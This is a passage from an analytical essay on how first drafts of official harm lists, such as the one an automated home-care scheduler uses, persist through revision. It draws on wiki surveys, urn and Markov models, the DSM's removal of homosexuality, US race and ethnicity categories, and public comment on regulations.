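Users contributed eight of New York's top ten ideas, but they also contributed 244 of the 269 ideas in the final pool, or 91%. If an idea's origin had nothing to do with its score, we would expect about nine of the top ten to be theirs. For the OECD we would expect about eight, and the actual number was seven. So an official's idea was, if anything, slightly more likely to reach the top ten than a user's. Salganik and Levy found that user ideas scored lower on average but varied more, and a large, varied set will usually contain some excellent ideas. The officials had probably discarded their weak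 ideas before the survey began.

The result is still useful for the argument about first drafts. If New York had kept to its own 25 ideas, it would have missed eight of the ten that respondents liked best, however good the average official idea was. The daughter needs the agency to find the few important harms that its engineers missed, which doesn't require relatives to be better than engineers at listing harms.

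Users changed the vocabulary too. The most popular idea in New York was to keep drinking water clean "by banning fracking in NYC's watershed". The office already cared about the watershed, but an official told the researchers that his colleagues would have written only about protecting it, without mentioning fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas. OECD staff liked "Teach to think, not to regurgitate" because nobody at the OECD would have put it that way. Other ideas were new in substance, such as connecting ships in port to the electricity grid so that they could switch off their engines. The official suggested that staff might not have given this priority because it combined energy and freight, which the office handled separately. These users were not limited to the terms in the first list, which counts against the strong form of the premise about vocabulary.

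The organisers still had the power of the gatekeeper in the voting models. New York activated 244 of the 464 ideas that users submitted, and the OECD activated 231 of 534. Both left out ideas that they judged inappropriate or duplicates. Removing duplicates is sensible but takes judgement. An official could have rejected the fracking idea as a duplicate of "protect the watershed", and the agency's staff might likewise decide that "too many strangers" is already covered by a line about staff training. An outsider could check such decisions if the agency published the rejected proposals next to the entries that they supposedly duplicated.

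Neither organisation drew respondents at random, so the scores describe only the people who took part. Some of New York's "user" ideas were suggestions that residents made at community meetings, which staff wrote down and later uploaded in bulk. Nobody recorded which ideas these were. An agency with elderly clients might want to offer similar help with submitting ideas.

### Who sees an addition

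Pew's voters rarely left the list, while New York's respondents expanded theirs more than tenfold. The most plausible reason is that only New York's survey showed additions to later respondents. If a voter named a sixth issue, Pew recorded it, but the next voter still heard the same five. In a wiki survey like New York's, later respondents see the new idea and can choose it over the original ones. Salganik and Levy also draw this contrast between wiki surveys and the traditional "other" box.

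Wiki surveys don't necessarily make people more inventive. New York received 464 ideas from 1,436 respondents, so at most 32% of them added anything, and the share must have been lower because some people contributed many ideas. The OECD's survey had the same ceiling. Most people in both surveys seem to have voted on the ideas they were shown, as Pew's voters did. But the site then showed a minority's additions to everyone else, so people who would never have thought of connecting ships to the grid could recognise it as a good idea.

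That fits the fault-tree results quite well. People are poor at estimating what a list leaves out but can judge a missing item once they see it. So a single relative who writes "too many strangers" could be enough to change what the others consider, if the agency shows them her words.

The comparison is not a controlled experiment. Pew asked for one answer about a vote already cast, while the wiki surveys invited suggestions from people interested enough to visit a website, and no one would expect a list of 25 ideas to cover everything a city could do. Any of these differences might explain some of the gap. The care agency could run a fairer test by giving every family the same three harms, then randomly assigning half of the families to a form with a private "other" box and half to a shared list where they can see and vote on one another's additions. If both groups submitted similar numbers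 of new harms, but only the second group ranked some of them above the original three, visibility would be the likely reason.

A shared list can still fail a minority, because the score averages over everyone who votes. Suppose that one family in five is dealing with distress over changing carers and would choose it over another harm 90% of the time, while the remaining families would do so 30% of the time. Its score would be

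0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 30 = 42,

below the 50 of an idea that wins as often as it loses. The agency might drop it as unpopular. But Salganik and Levy's fuller model estimates how much each respondent values each idea before it calculates any averages, so the agency could also work out a score for the affected families alone. In this example it would be 90, and whoever reads the results would have to decide which of the two scores puts a harm on the list.

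## Under what conditions does repeated revision remove the first draft's advantage?

Defenders of revision who give the erosion reply can accept that forms discourage complaints, relatives overlook gaps and managers control agendas, and still expect the first list to stop mattering eventually. If the care agency reviews its list every year, each review is another chance to notice what the last one missed.

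### A starting point without authority

The reply draws on fallibilism, the view that any of our beliefs might be wrong. The American philosopher Charles Peirce, who named the view in the late nineteenth century, thought that inquiry corrects its own mistakes if people continue it long enough. In a lecture in 1960, Karl Popper argued that philosophers had spent too long asking which sources of knowledge deserve our trust. He thought no source has that kind of authority, so we should ask how to find and remove our errors. On this view, a scientist can get a hypothesis from a dream, as long as she then tests it severely.

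On this view, the exclusion critique is wrong to start with who wrote the list. Even if two managers and a programmer wrote the agency's list in an afternoon, people would have reason to trust it after thirty reviews in which anyone could challenge any entry or gap, because it would have survived their criticism. A committee of clients would also have overlooked some harms, so its list would have needed the same thirty reviews.

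This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a partial first draft taints everything after it. But it assumes that people find and correct the errors, and simple models can show how often they need to succeed.

### Two agencies with different first lists

Imagine two agencies that differ only in their first lists. One list includes distress over changing carers and the other doesn't. At each annual review, an agency whose list lacks distress adds it with probability a, and an agency whose list includes it drops it with probability b. If pₙ is the probability that distress is on the list after n reviews, then

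pₙ₊₁ = a + (1 − a − b) pₙ.

One agency starts at p = 1 and the other at p = 0. Each review multiplies the gap between them by 1 − a − b, which is the share of the first list's influence that survives the review. If a and b are both 0.1, about 11% of the gap is left after ten reviews. If they are both 0.01, about 82% is left. With annual reviews, the gap takes about three years to halve in the first case and 34 in the second, so the frequency of review alone doesn't determine how long the first list's influence lasts.

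Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, use the same two-state model to study how languages change as one generation learns from another. They show that the long-run probability of being in a state depends only on the two chances of moving between states. Here, if a is the chance that a review adds distress to the list and b is the chance that a review removes it, the long-run probability that the list includes distress is a/(a + b), whether or not the first list included it. There are two exceptions. If a and b are both 0, the list never changes. If both are 1, every review reverses the one before, so the first list and the number of reviews together determine the present list.

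The model assumes that a and b stay the same from year to year. In practice, a list may get harder to change as proofs, staff training and contracts build up around it. Suppose a and b both start at 0.1 and halve every year. The gap then levels off at about 65% of its original size, however many reviews the agency holds. The first list's influence disappears only if the yearly chances of change add up to infinity, and here they add up to 0.4.

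### When early choices reinforce themselves

Sometimes past choices also make similar choices more likely. Suppose the agency has one day a week to investigate harms. It picks a report at random from its files and spends the day on that kind of harm, which produces one more report of the same kind. The files start with nine reports on falls and one on distress, so distress has a 10% share. The expected share after the first week is

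(1/10 × 2/11) + (9/10 × 1/11) = 1/10.

Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, after a model in which someone draws a coloured ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) explains that the share of a colour is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its present value. The expected share of distress is therefore still 10% after a thousand weeks.

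The share of any particular agency's attention that goes to distress will settle at a level nobody can predict. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the distribution of these levels and notes that economists who rediscovered the effect called it lock-in. With one report on distress against nine others, distress has a 37% chance of ending up with less than a twentieth of the agency's attention and about a 0.2% chance of ending up with more than half. If the files contained no report on distress, the agency would never investigate it.

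This weakens the erosion reply, but it doesn't mean the first drafter has all the power. If the files start with one report of each kind, the final share of either kind is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, so it depends mostly on which reports the agency happens to draw in the first few weeks.

A small change to the rule removes the influence of the starting point. In an urn that Bernard Friedman described in 1949, each draw also adds some balls of the colour that was not drawn. Pemantle reports that each colour's share tends to one half wherever it began, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other. The agency could copy this by following each day on a familiar harm with a shorter inquiry into a neglected one.

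How fast the first draft's advantage shrinks depends heavily on the proportions of balls added. If each draw adds α balls of the colour drawn and β of the other, the expected distance from one half shrinks roughly in line with n^(−2β/(α + β)), where n is the number of draws. With three balls against one, the distance halves whenever the number of draws quadruples. With 1,000 against one, halving it takes about 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many draws, which is more than any agency could make. One half may also be the wrong share for distress. In urns where every draw adds some balls of every colour, the limit depends only on the rule for adding balls, so whoever wrote that rule controls the outcome.

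The economist Brian Arthur studied reinforcement in markets where people choose between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauges, since a railway gains more from a gauge that more of its neighbours use. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows that small early events can leave an economy stuck with an inferior technology, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not shift it. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes his basic case, in which each newcomer is equally likely to favour either technology. Eventually one technology gets so far ahead that all newcomers choose it, whatever their own taste.

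We can apply this to care agencies that choose in turn between the old harm list and a new one that includes distress. Half prefer the old list by ten points, and the other half prefer the new one by the same margin. Each earlier adopter of a list adds one point to its value, because shared software and certificates cost less. Once a list leads by 11 adopters, even agencies that prefer the other list will choose it. If neither list has a head start, each wins half the time. If the old list starts with eight more adopters, it wins with probability 19/22, or about 86%. If it starts with 11 more, every new agency chooses it.

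Pierson (2000), in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, argues that political choices can also reinforce themselves, and that some become almost impossible to reverse. He thinks politics is especially prone to this for four reasons: it relies on collective action, it is dense with institutions, it is complex and opaque, and people with authority can use that authority to gain more power over others. Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson’s Path Dependence)* (2008) applies these reasons to the American Congress. The last reason matters most for the two-state model, because a supplier that runs the revision channel could demand stronger evidence each year, which would lower a. In the erosion reply, the chance of correction is a property of the procedure, but people who benefit from the present list may be able to change the procedure.

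Pierson gives reasons to expect lock-in to be common in politics, but they don't show that any particular list has locked in. Researchers can test this for a single agency by checking whether adding a new category gets harder or easier as the list gets older.

### Whose assumptions replace the first drafter's?

When the first list stops mattering, something else must determine what later lists contain. Griffiths and Kalish study this with a chain of learners. Each learner hears examples from the one before, works out which language probably produced them, and then produces examples for the next. The learners use Bayes' rule to combine the examples with a prior, which is how probable they thought each language was before they heard anything. They all have the same prior.

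If each learner picks a language at random, in proportion to the probability she has worked out for it, the chance that a learner speaks a given language approaches that language's prior probability as the chain grows. The first learner's examples lose their influence because they enter the chain only once, while the prior affects every step.

Suppose each learner is a new panel of engineers that infers from its predecessors' records which of two harm lists they used. The lists agree on half of all cases, 5% of the records are wrong, and every panel gives the narrower list a prior probability of 60%. Griffiths and Kalish's formulas imply that about 40% of the first list's influence remains after each change of panel, so only about 1% is left after five changes. From then on, each panel has about a 60% chance of using the narrower list.

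Committees don't usually choose at random. If every panel instead picks whichever list seems most probable, the narrower list's long-run share rises from 60% to about 95%, because each panel's slight lean toward that list decides every case where the records fit both lists equally well. Clients who need the wider list would still lose nearly every time, even long after the original drafters had left.

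People seem to behave somewhat like these learners. In *Iterated Learning* (Kalish and colleagues, 2007), participants learned a mathematical function from earlier participants, and the results drifted towards the learners' own biases, as the theory predicted. The participants had no financial stake in the function, so the experiment can't show what would happen if the panel members worked for the supplier.

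The theory also assumes that the learners see only their predecessors' output. If each panel also visited clients at home, what it saw there would affect its conclusions too. Defenders of revision need outside evidence like this, because panels that only read one another's files could still keep their own errors after removing those in the first draft.

### Evidence that can never count

Another mathematical result seems more favourable to revision. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people with different priors who watch the same stream of events will come to agree about the future, under one condition. The two must "agree on what events are possible", as Miller and Sanchirico (1996) put it in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*. More exactly, if Q and P are their probabilities, Q must give probability zero to every event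 that has probability zero under P. Then, with probability 1 according to Q, the largest difference between their forecasts, across all future events, shrinks to zero.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, presents the proof and a simulation. The proof follows the ratio of the probabilities the two people gave to the data so far, which settles at a positive number. This could not happen if they kept making different predictions. In the simulation, a sceptic starts out believing that a coin has an 11% chance of landing heads, and an optimist believes 89%. The true figure is 65%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about one percentage point.

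Their forecasts of the whole future converge more slowly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between them falls from 0.99 to 0.23 over the 600 tosses. QuantEcon also simulated 80 coins that mostly landed tails, and the average distance was still about 0.3 after 2,000 tosses. The forecasts converged most slowly for coins that landed heads less than 0.4% of the time, because the optimist initially considered such coins extremely unlikely. A manager and a relative who disagree about a rare harm could likewise need far more records to agree than the agency will ever have.

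If the condition fails, more data may not help at all. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by a number that depends on the evidence, so a probability that starts at zero stays at zero. In QuantEcon's example, one person is certain that a coin's chance of heads is 30% and another is certain that it is 75%. Neither learns anything, however long they watch the coin.

Leaving a harm off the list in the agency's scheduler is worse than giving a hypothesis zero probability. Someone who gives a hypothesis zero probability has made a mistake about the facts. The scheduler may correctly forecast that a client will see 28 carers in four weeks and still count no harm, because it doesn't estimate the definition of harm from data. If its world model also lacks a variable for the number of carers, the scheduler can't record the evidence either.

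The engineers are in a different position because they can think about things their model leaves out. Most would agree at once that changing carers might upset somebody. The zero comes from the model they are using, which they can replace.

### Bringing in a variable from outside

Statisticians regularly check a fitted model against the data and change it when the two disagree. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) explains why they need to. A Bayesian program assigns all its probability to its hypotheses, but the scientist using it isn't certain that any of them is exactly true. Calculating which of several models is most probable can't reveal a fault that they all share. Gelman and Shalizi think that checking and changing models is closer to Popper's testing than to the steady accumulation of evidence that philosophers often associate with Bayesian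 methods.

They give an example from their own work on American elections. Their first model assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs of the survey answers showed that the model didn't fit, so they let the effect vary between states. They found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, they also wanted to estimate how different ethnic groups had voted, and had to expand the model again.

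This supports the erosion reply, since the researchers found a gap in their own model and filled it. But they had two advantages. The surveys already recorded each voter's state, income and vote, so the researchers had the evidence against the old model before they thought to look for it. The agency's incident forms have no code for distress, so a similar check might find only some unexplained refusals of tablets. The researchers could also change their model without asking permission.

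Gelman and Shalizi add that every model in social science is false, and that with enough data an analyst could reject any of them. If so, the agency will easily find mismatches between the scheduler's model and real life, and will have to decide which ones deserve a new variable. A reviewer who cares about costs might look into unexplained overtime but ignore crying. The daughter therefore needs a record that can contain her complaint, a reviewer who takes it seriously, and somebody with the authority to have the model rebuilt.

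A written category for "other harm reported by a client" would provide the record. The verifier could not prove much about such a vague category, but the agency could count the reports, read them and publish the total.

### The clients who wait

All these results concern what a list contains in the long run, but clients care at least as much about how long a missing harm takes to be added. In the two-state model, this takes 1/a reviews on average. If a is 0.1 and reviews are annual, the average wait is ten years. With 200 clients in distress at any time, that is 24,000 months of distress. If a is 0.01, the average wait is a century and the total is ten times larger. Yet if b equals a in both cases, both agencies have a 50% long-run chance of having distress on their lists.

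Home-care clients are old, and many will die or move to a nursing home before the list changes, so for them the first list is in effect permanent. A client who stays with the agency for three annual reviews has a 27% chance of seeing distress added if a is 0.1, and a 3% chance if a is 0.01.

Popper admired science partly because a hypothesis can fail without hurting the person who holds it. An error in a harm list, by contrast, comes to light when a client is frightened, and the drafters who made it lose nothing. Fallibilists can rightly reply that any first list, even one written by clients, would leave somebody waiting for a revision. But the people who wait will tend to be those the drafters didn't know or think about, and if later panels resemble the drafters, the same people will wait again.

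The agency could reduce this harm without revising its list faster. For example, while a proposal is under review, it could assign a small, regular team to anyone who complains that their carers keep changing. Managers would have to arrange this by hand, the certificate wouldn't cover it, and some clients might complain just to get better service. But clients would no longer have to wait for a variable, a proof and a vote before getting help.

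### Five revision rules and their costs

Different revision rules change different parts of these models. The next table compares an ordinary annual review with two alternatives. One is an expiry date, after which every category lapses unless the panel adopts it again. The other is a reversed burden of proof, under which the agency must add a proposed harm unless it shows that it is rare or trivial. The values of a and b are invented.

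| Rule | a | b | First list's influence left after ten reviews | Long-run chance that distress is on the list | Average wait if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 0.05 | 0.02 | 48% | 71% | 20 years |
| Expiry date | 0.05 | 0.20 | 6% | 20% | 20 years |
| Reversed burden | 0.20 | 0.02 | 8% | 91% | 5 years |

Expiry removes the first list's influence slightly faster than a reversed burden does, but mainly because the panel keeps losing categories. It also doesn't shorten the wait. Erasing the first draft is therefore a poor goal in itself, and the agency should care more about raising a than b. Another drawback of expiry is that a poor default strengthens whoever proposes the replacement, as Oregon's school budgets suggest.

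The agency could avoid both problems by keeping the list in force and letting its refusals expire instead. A rejected proposal would automatically come back after two years, so the daughter, or whoever took up her cause, would not have to start again. The panel would spend some of its time reconsidering bad ideas.

A reversed burden looks best in the table because distress is a real harm. Suppose families make 50 proposals, ten about serious harms and 40 about trivial ones. Under the ordinary burden, the agency accepts three of the serious proposals and one of the trivial ones. Under the reversed burden, it accepts nine serious and 15 trivial. The list gains six more serious harms and 14 more trivial ones, each of which needs a measure, data and a proof. The scheduler has to satisfy every category at once, which could leave it with no acceptable rota. Limiting how many new categories can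 enter each year would help, but somebody would have to choose which ones.

In most of the voting models, lasting power came from controlling proposals, so moving that control from the supplier to an independent gatekeeper should matter more than changing who votes. Griffiths and Kalish's result suggests that the gatekeeper also needs a different view of what harm is. A gatekeeper from another company who had the same training as the supplier's engineers would probably have the same prior, and the list would drift towards the same place. This is a reason to give affected people some control, as *DisaBench* did with a veto. However, a gatekeeper with a different view may know less about what engineers can measure and may admit proposals that nobody can turn into variables.

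Fresh elicitation means asking people about harms without showing them the old list. The best evidence for it is Pew's 2008 survey, where voters who had not heard a list of issues were more than five times as likely to name one that wasn't on it. If leaving out the old list raised *a* by the same factor, from 0.05 to about 0.27, the average wait would fall from 20 years to under four. The real gain would surely be smaller, because naming a harm is only the first step toward adding it to the list.

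Starting over also wastes some of what the agency has learned. Relatives who work from a blank page may not think of data breaches, which most of them have never experienced, and a panel that relied on their answers alone would drop a sensible category. Collecting the new answers first and then combining them with the old list would be safer, because elicitation would then raise a without raising b. Somebody has to decide which new answers repeat old entries, as officials did in New York's wiki survey, and the agency has to pay for the interviews each time.

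Keeping rival lists in use makes lock-in less likely. In the urn, a colour with no balls can never return, and in Arthur's model a technology that falls too far behind gets no new adopters. A second list with a guaranteed place would keep the distress category in use somewhere, and would produce data about it, even while most agencies followed the first list. But each list needs its own proofs, and agencies would lose some of the savings of sharing one. If agencies could choose freely between lists, many would pick the easier one, and clients would find it hard to tell what a certificate covered.

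A more limited version is the kind of branch ARIA describes, which would only score the rotas and leave the official list in force. It would put no certificate at risk, and it would not directly give anyone a regular carer. But the families would have a monthly count of the clients whose distress the official list does not cover, which they could take to the next review.

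## What happened to older official classifications that were open to revision?

American psychiatrists have revised their manual of mental disorders several times, and the federal government has revised its categories for race and ethnicity twice. Agencies invite public comment on draft regulations so often that political scientists can count the results, although the process doesn't produce a single list.

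| | Psychiatric manual | Race and ethnicity categories | Public comment on regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drafter | American Psychiatric Association, 1952 | Office of Management and Budget (OMB) with other federal agencies, 1977 | The agency that writes the rule |
| Who could propose changes | Psychiatrists, and later activists who forced their way in | Anyone, once OMB opened a review | Anyone, once the agency publishes a draft |
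| Who decided | The association's board, then its members | OMB | The agency, often after OMB review |
| What changed | Homosexuality left the manual | One category split in 1997, and another was added in 2024 | Some rules, more often at the request of business |
| Time taken | 21 years, and 14 more for the successor diagnoses | 47 years to add the category, which the main surveys still do not use | Usually weeks or months of comment |
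| What remained | A diagnosis for people distressed by their homosexuality, until 1987 | All four original races, one of them divided | Whatever the agency chose to keep |

### Homosexuality in the psychiatric manual

The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) lists the conditions that American psychiatrists diagnose. The first edition, in 1952, called homosexuality a "sociopathic personality disturbance". *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015) attributes this to the influence of psychoanalysts who, unlike Freud, considered homosexuality an illness and claimed to cure it. The German psychiatrist Richard von Krafft-Ebing had already described it as a degenerative disorder in 1886, and many religions had condemned it long before that. The drafters of the 1952 edition wrote down what much of their profession already believed, so the entry might have lasted just as long if somebody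 else had written it.

Their evidence had a similar fault to the care agency's incident log. Psychiatrists mostly studied people who had come to them for treatment, and some theorists drew on prisoners, so they rarely met gay men living ordinary lives. In the late 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker avoided this fault in a small study. She gave psychological tests to 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of them patients, and found no more signs of disturbance in the gay group. When the association revised its manual in 1968, it merely moved homosexuality to a new heading, "sexual deviation".

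Some early gay organisations accepted that homosexuality was an illness, since the usual alternative was to call it immoral, and they worked with psychiatrists who offered cures. Other activists thought the diagnosis was a major cause of the stigma around homosexuality. After the Stonewall riots of 1969 in New York, they disrupted the association's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971. The association responded with panels where activists could speak. At the 1972 panel, the psychiatrist John Fryer appeared in disguise as "Dr. H Anonymous", because he had good reason to fear for his career if colleagues learned he was gay.

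From then on, the association's own committees handled the change. Robert Spitzer, who chaired a subcommittee on the question, looked for what the recognised disorders had in common. He concluded that nearly all of them regularly caused distress or generally impaired people's social functioning, and that homosexuality did not. This definition of mental disorder, which Drescher calls novel, came from an insider and allowed the committees to act on the activists' complaint. In December 1973 the board voted to remove the diagnosis.

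Psychoanalysts who wanted to keep the diagnosis then petitioned for a referendum of all the members, held in 1974. People defending the first list could thus use the open procedure too. About 10,000 members voted, and 58% upheld the board's decision. But the board had in effect changed the default before the vote. Members voted on whether they favoured its decision, not on whether homosexuality was a disorder, so a psychiatrist who had doubts about homosexuality but trusted the committees could vote in favour.

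Part of the old entry survived under other names. The manual now contained "sexual orientation disturbance", for people who were distressed by their attraction to their own sex and wanted to change. The 1980 edition replaced it with "ego-dystonic homosexuality", which meant much the same. Drescher says the first diagnosis legitimised therapies meant to make people heterosexual, and presumably helped therapists claim insurance payments for them. Critics asked whether short people unhappy about their height had a mental disorder too. The association dropped the second diagnosis in 1987, partly because it did not fit the manual's own definition of a disorder.

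By the time American psychiatrists abandoned this compromise in 1987, others had adopted it. *Proposed declassification of disease categories related to sexual orientation* (Cochran, Drescher and colleagues, 2014) describes how the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, approved in 1990, removed homosexuality itself but included an ego-dystonic diagnosis.

The activists' task was easier than the daughter's in one respect, because removing a category didn't require anyone to find a way to measure it, collect data or set a threshold.

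### A missing category in American statistics

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued its race and ethnicity directive in 1977 so that federal agencies would use the same categories. Agencies needed the data largely because of new duties to enforce civil rights laws. The directive listed four races and separately distinguished Hispanic from non-Hispanic origin. As reprinted in OMB's *Recommendations From the Interagency Committee* (1997), it defined a White person as someone with origins among the original peoples of "Europe, North Africa, or the Middle East". Pew Research Center's *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (2026) traces this wording to immigration law and lawsuits from the early 1900s. Like the first drafters of the psychiatric manual, the directive's first drafters wrote down a classification they had inherited.

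OMB began a review in 1993, after criticism that the categories no longer reflected the country's diversity. The review's rules, set out in OMB's *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data* (1997), gave the existing list a clear advantage. It was the starting point, and any change had to rest on sound research. A change also needed an assessment of how well the new figures could be compared with the old ones, and a "crosswalk", a method of converting between the two. These last two requirements could only ever apply to people who wanted a change, but they were sensible. Without a crosswalk, a researcher who sees White unemployment fall can't tell whether people found jobs or OMB moved them to another category.

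Organised public comments helped Native Hawaiians change the list, even though the committee of agencies advising OMB had recommended keeping them in "Asian or Pacific Islander". About 7,000 people sent in preprinted postcards opposing the recommendation, and Hawaii's congressional delegation and legislature agreed with them. They wanted Native Hawaiians to share a single category with American Indians and Alaska Natives, as indigenous peoples. OMB rejected both proposals and split the old category into "Asian" and "Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander".

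In the same review, OMB turned down proposals for a Middle Eastern or North African category. It explained in its later decision, OMB (2024), that the public had not agreed on how to define one, for example by shared language or by geography. It left the subject for further research, which only the government could do on the necessary scale. In 2015 the Census Bureau tested new questions on a sample of 1.2 million homes and interviewed about 75,000 households a second time. When the form offered the category, 76% of the people covered by the bureau's working definition chose it.

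The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2016) opened a review limited to four topics, including whether to add a Middle Eastern or North African category. The 2020 census still used the old categories. A new working group started in 2022, and the public sent more than 20,000 comments on its proposals. Nearly all the comments about the new category supported it, and OMB adopted it in March 2024, 27 years after rejecting it.

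### Arguing for a category without its numbers

People who asked for a Middle Eastern or North African category had to argue for it without the statistics it would have produced. The Census Bureau counted people who gave their origin as Lebanese, Iranian or Egyptian as White. Its 2020 form had a space under "White" for people to write in their origins, and about 3.5 million wrote in Middle Eastern or North African ones. Pew Research Center thinks this is probably too low, because it leaves out everyone who ticked "White" and wrote nothing.

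The size of the Middle Eastern and North African population is uncertain, and Pew's own estimates for 2024 vary with who is counted. If Pew counts only people who report Middle Eastern or North African ancestry, the figure is 3.1 million. Adding people by birthplace, language spoken at home and reported race, and then those who live with a parent or grandparent already counted, raises it to 5.2 million, about two-thirds more.

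Suppose that 52,000 people in this population have a certain disease. The rate is 1% if the population is 5.2 million, but nearly 1.7% if it is 3.1 million. A clinic trying to show that the rate is unusually high could easily fail because the population's size is disputed. If hospitals record the patients as White, the clinic won't have the count of patients either. In KPBS's *Advocates urge El Cajon to support more accurate counting* (2026), an advocate said it is hard to learn what people need "when you're invisible from the data".

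Hispanic respondents left more evidence that the categories did not fit them. In 2020, 43.5% of them, over 23 million people, gave no race or chose only "Some Other Race". OMB treated this as one of the main signs that its standards needed revision, and in 2024 it merged the separate questions on race and Hispanic origin. A Lebanese American who ticked "White" left no such evidence, and there is none when the care agency's staff record a distressed client's refusal of her tablets as a missed dose.

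People also dispute who belongs in the new category. Several commenters wanted it to include Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese, but OMB did not list these groups because most of their members had not chosen the category in the 2015 test. Pew reports that in the same test, 99% of Yemenis identified with the category but only 39% of Israelis did.

### A revision that did not reach the forms

Adopting the category did not put it into use. Federal agencies had until 2029 to comply and first had to send OMB their plans. In September 2025 OMB extended the deadline for these plans by six months, according to Ogletree Deakins' *OMB Extends Deadlines on Race/Ethnicity Data Overhaul*. It then extended the deadline by another year, to March 2027 (OMB, 2026). Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* reported that the Census Bureau gave notice in May 2026 that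 its next American Community Survey, a large annual sample survey, would use the 1997 categories.

In September 2026 the Census Bureau went further and proposed a rule, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), that would end all questions about race and ethnicity in the 2030 census. Every census since the first, in 1790, has covered the subject, according to Texas Public Radio's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). In early December Talking Points Memo's *The Census Bureau’s Eyebrow-Raising Justification for Sweeping 2030 Changes* described leaked drafts in which the bureau planned to go ahead. The bureau had not yet published a final rule, and Congress has final authority over the census.

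OMB wrote the 1977 list and also controlled its revision, so the list may have lasted because it came first or because of that control. These reversals help to separate the two explanations. Between 2024 and 2026, the office and the inherited list stayed the same, but the administration changed. One administration added a category, and the next delayed it and proposed dropping the question from the census. We would expect this if power lies with whoever controls revision. The first list still mattered, because when the Census Bureau dropped the new standards from its survey, it went back to the 1997 version.

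Some local governments have kept the new category in use. San Diego County added it to its own documents in 2024, and a 2025 California law requires state and local agencies to offer categories for the major groups, though this will take years to carry out. In El Cajon, a city in San Diego County, one campaigner had spoken at five council meetings by August 2026 and received thanks but no follow-up. The deputy mayor supported his resolution but needed another councilmember to join her before she could put it on the agenda.

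### Do public comments change regulations?

Before an American federal agency issues a regulation, it usually has to publish a draft and consider written comments, which anyone may send. The agency writes the first version and also decides what to change.

Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that businesses had an important influence on the final rules and other commenters did not. Businesses' influence also grew with their share of the comments. Earlier studies had not found this. Part of the reason for the influence could be that companies know what a rule will cost them and can give the agency figures that it lacks. The burdens would still be unequal, since a company can collect such figures in the course of its work.

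Outside attention also seems to matter. In *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, Yackee (2006) studied forty rules and 1,444 interest group comments and found that attention from Congress limited the groups' influence, while attention from the president did not.

Newer research is more encouraging for groups outside business. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar, interviewed in Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, finds that agencies change rules in response to interest groups' comments, especially comments from coalitions of different kinds of organisation. By this account, the daughter would do better to write jointly with a carers' union and a dementia charity than to collect a hundred identical letters from relatives. The postcards from Hawaii suggest that identical messages can also work, at least when elected politicians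 support them.

A large number of comments may achieve little if the agency has already decided. The proposed census rule drew about 150,000 comments by its deadline in November 2026, a third of which mentioned schools, according to Education Week's *Changes to Census Could Affect School Funding, Programs* (2026). Hands Off Our Census, a coalition against the rule, counted 88% as opposed. The leaked drafts said only that "numerous comments" had supported the proposal and numerous others had opposed it, so a reader could not tell whether the public was evenly divided or overwhelmingly against it. An agency may have good reasons to disagree with most of the comments it receives.

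Interest groups may well have more influence before a draft is public. OMB reviews many regulations before agencies publish them, and interest groups can ask to meet its staff. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) studied more than 1,500 regulations that went through this review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. An earlier count by the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, found that 65% of participants in such meetings represented regulated industries and 12% represented public interest groups. Rules discussed at a meeting were 29% more likely to change, so if 50 in 100 rules changed without a meeting, about 65 in 100 would change with one. Some of this difference is probably because lobbyists ask for meetings about rules they think they can change.

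However, OMB reviews rules that agencies have already drafted. Susan Webb Yackee has argued that groups also act earlier, while officials are still gathering information, and can keep subjects out of a proposal as well as put them in. This is hard to measure because researchers usually detect influence by comparing two versions of a rule, and they have nothing to compare if a company persuades an agency never to write one. OMB's 2016 review shows how much an early choice can settle, because limiting it to four topics ruled out every other change before the public could comment.

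### When other systems depend on a list

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star explain in *Sorting Things Out* (1999) why official lists get harder to change. People build new systems on top of old ones, and each new system inherits the inertia of the old. Users stop noticing a classification that works well. Eventually so many organisations depend on it that nobody can change the whole arrangement, and the public loses its say even though nobody decided to exclude it.

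By 1997 the federal race and ethnicity categories appeared in the census, household surveys, school registration forms, mortgage applications and medical research. Some state agencies and legislatures opposed letting people choose more than one race because it would be costly and difficult to carry out. The Office of Management and Budget allowed more than five years for full adoption of its 1997 revision and five years for its 2024 revision. A new administration took office before the work on the second revision was finished.

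This inertia doesn't affect everyone equally. Advocates of a new category had to meet demands for research and comparability, but the Census Bureau could propose to drop the whole subject in one document. Commenters warned that this would also make smaller surveys less accurate, because they rely on the census to estimate the size of each group. In the leaked drafts, the bureau planned to proceed anyway. When people depend on a list, changing it causes them problems, and often someone else makes the decision.

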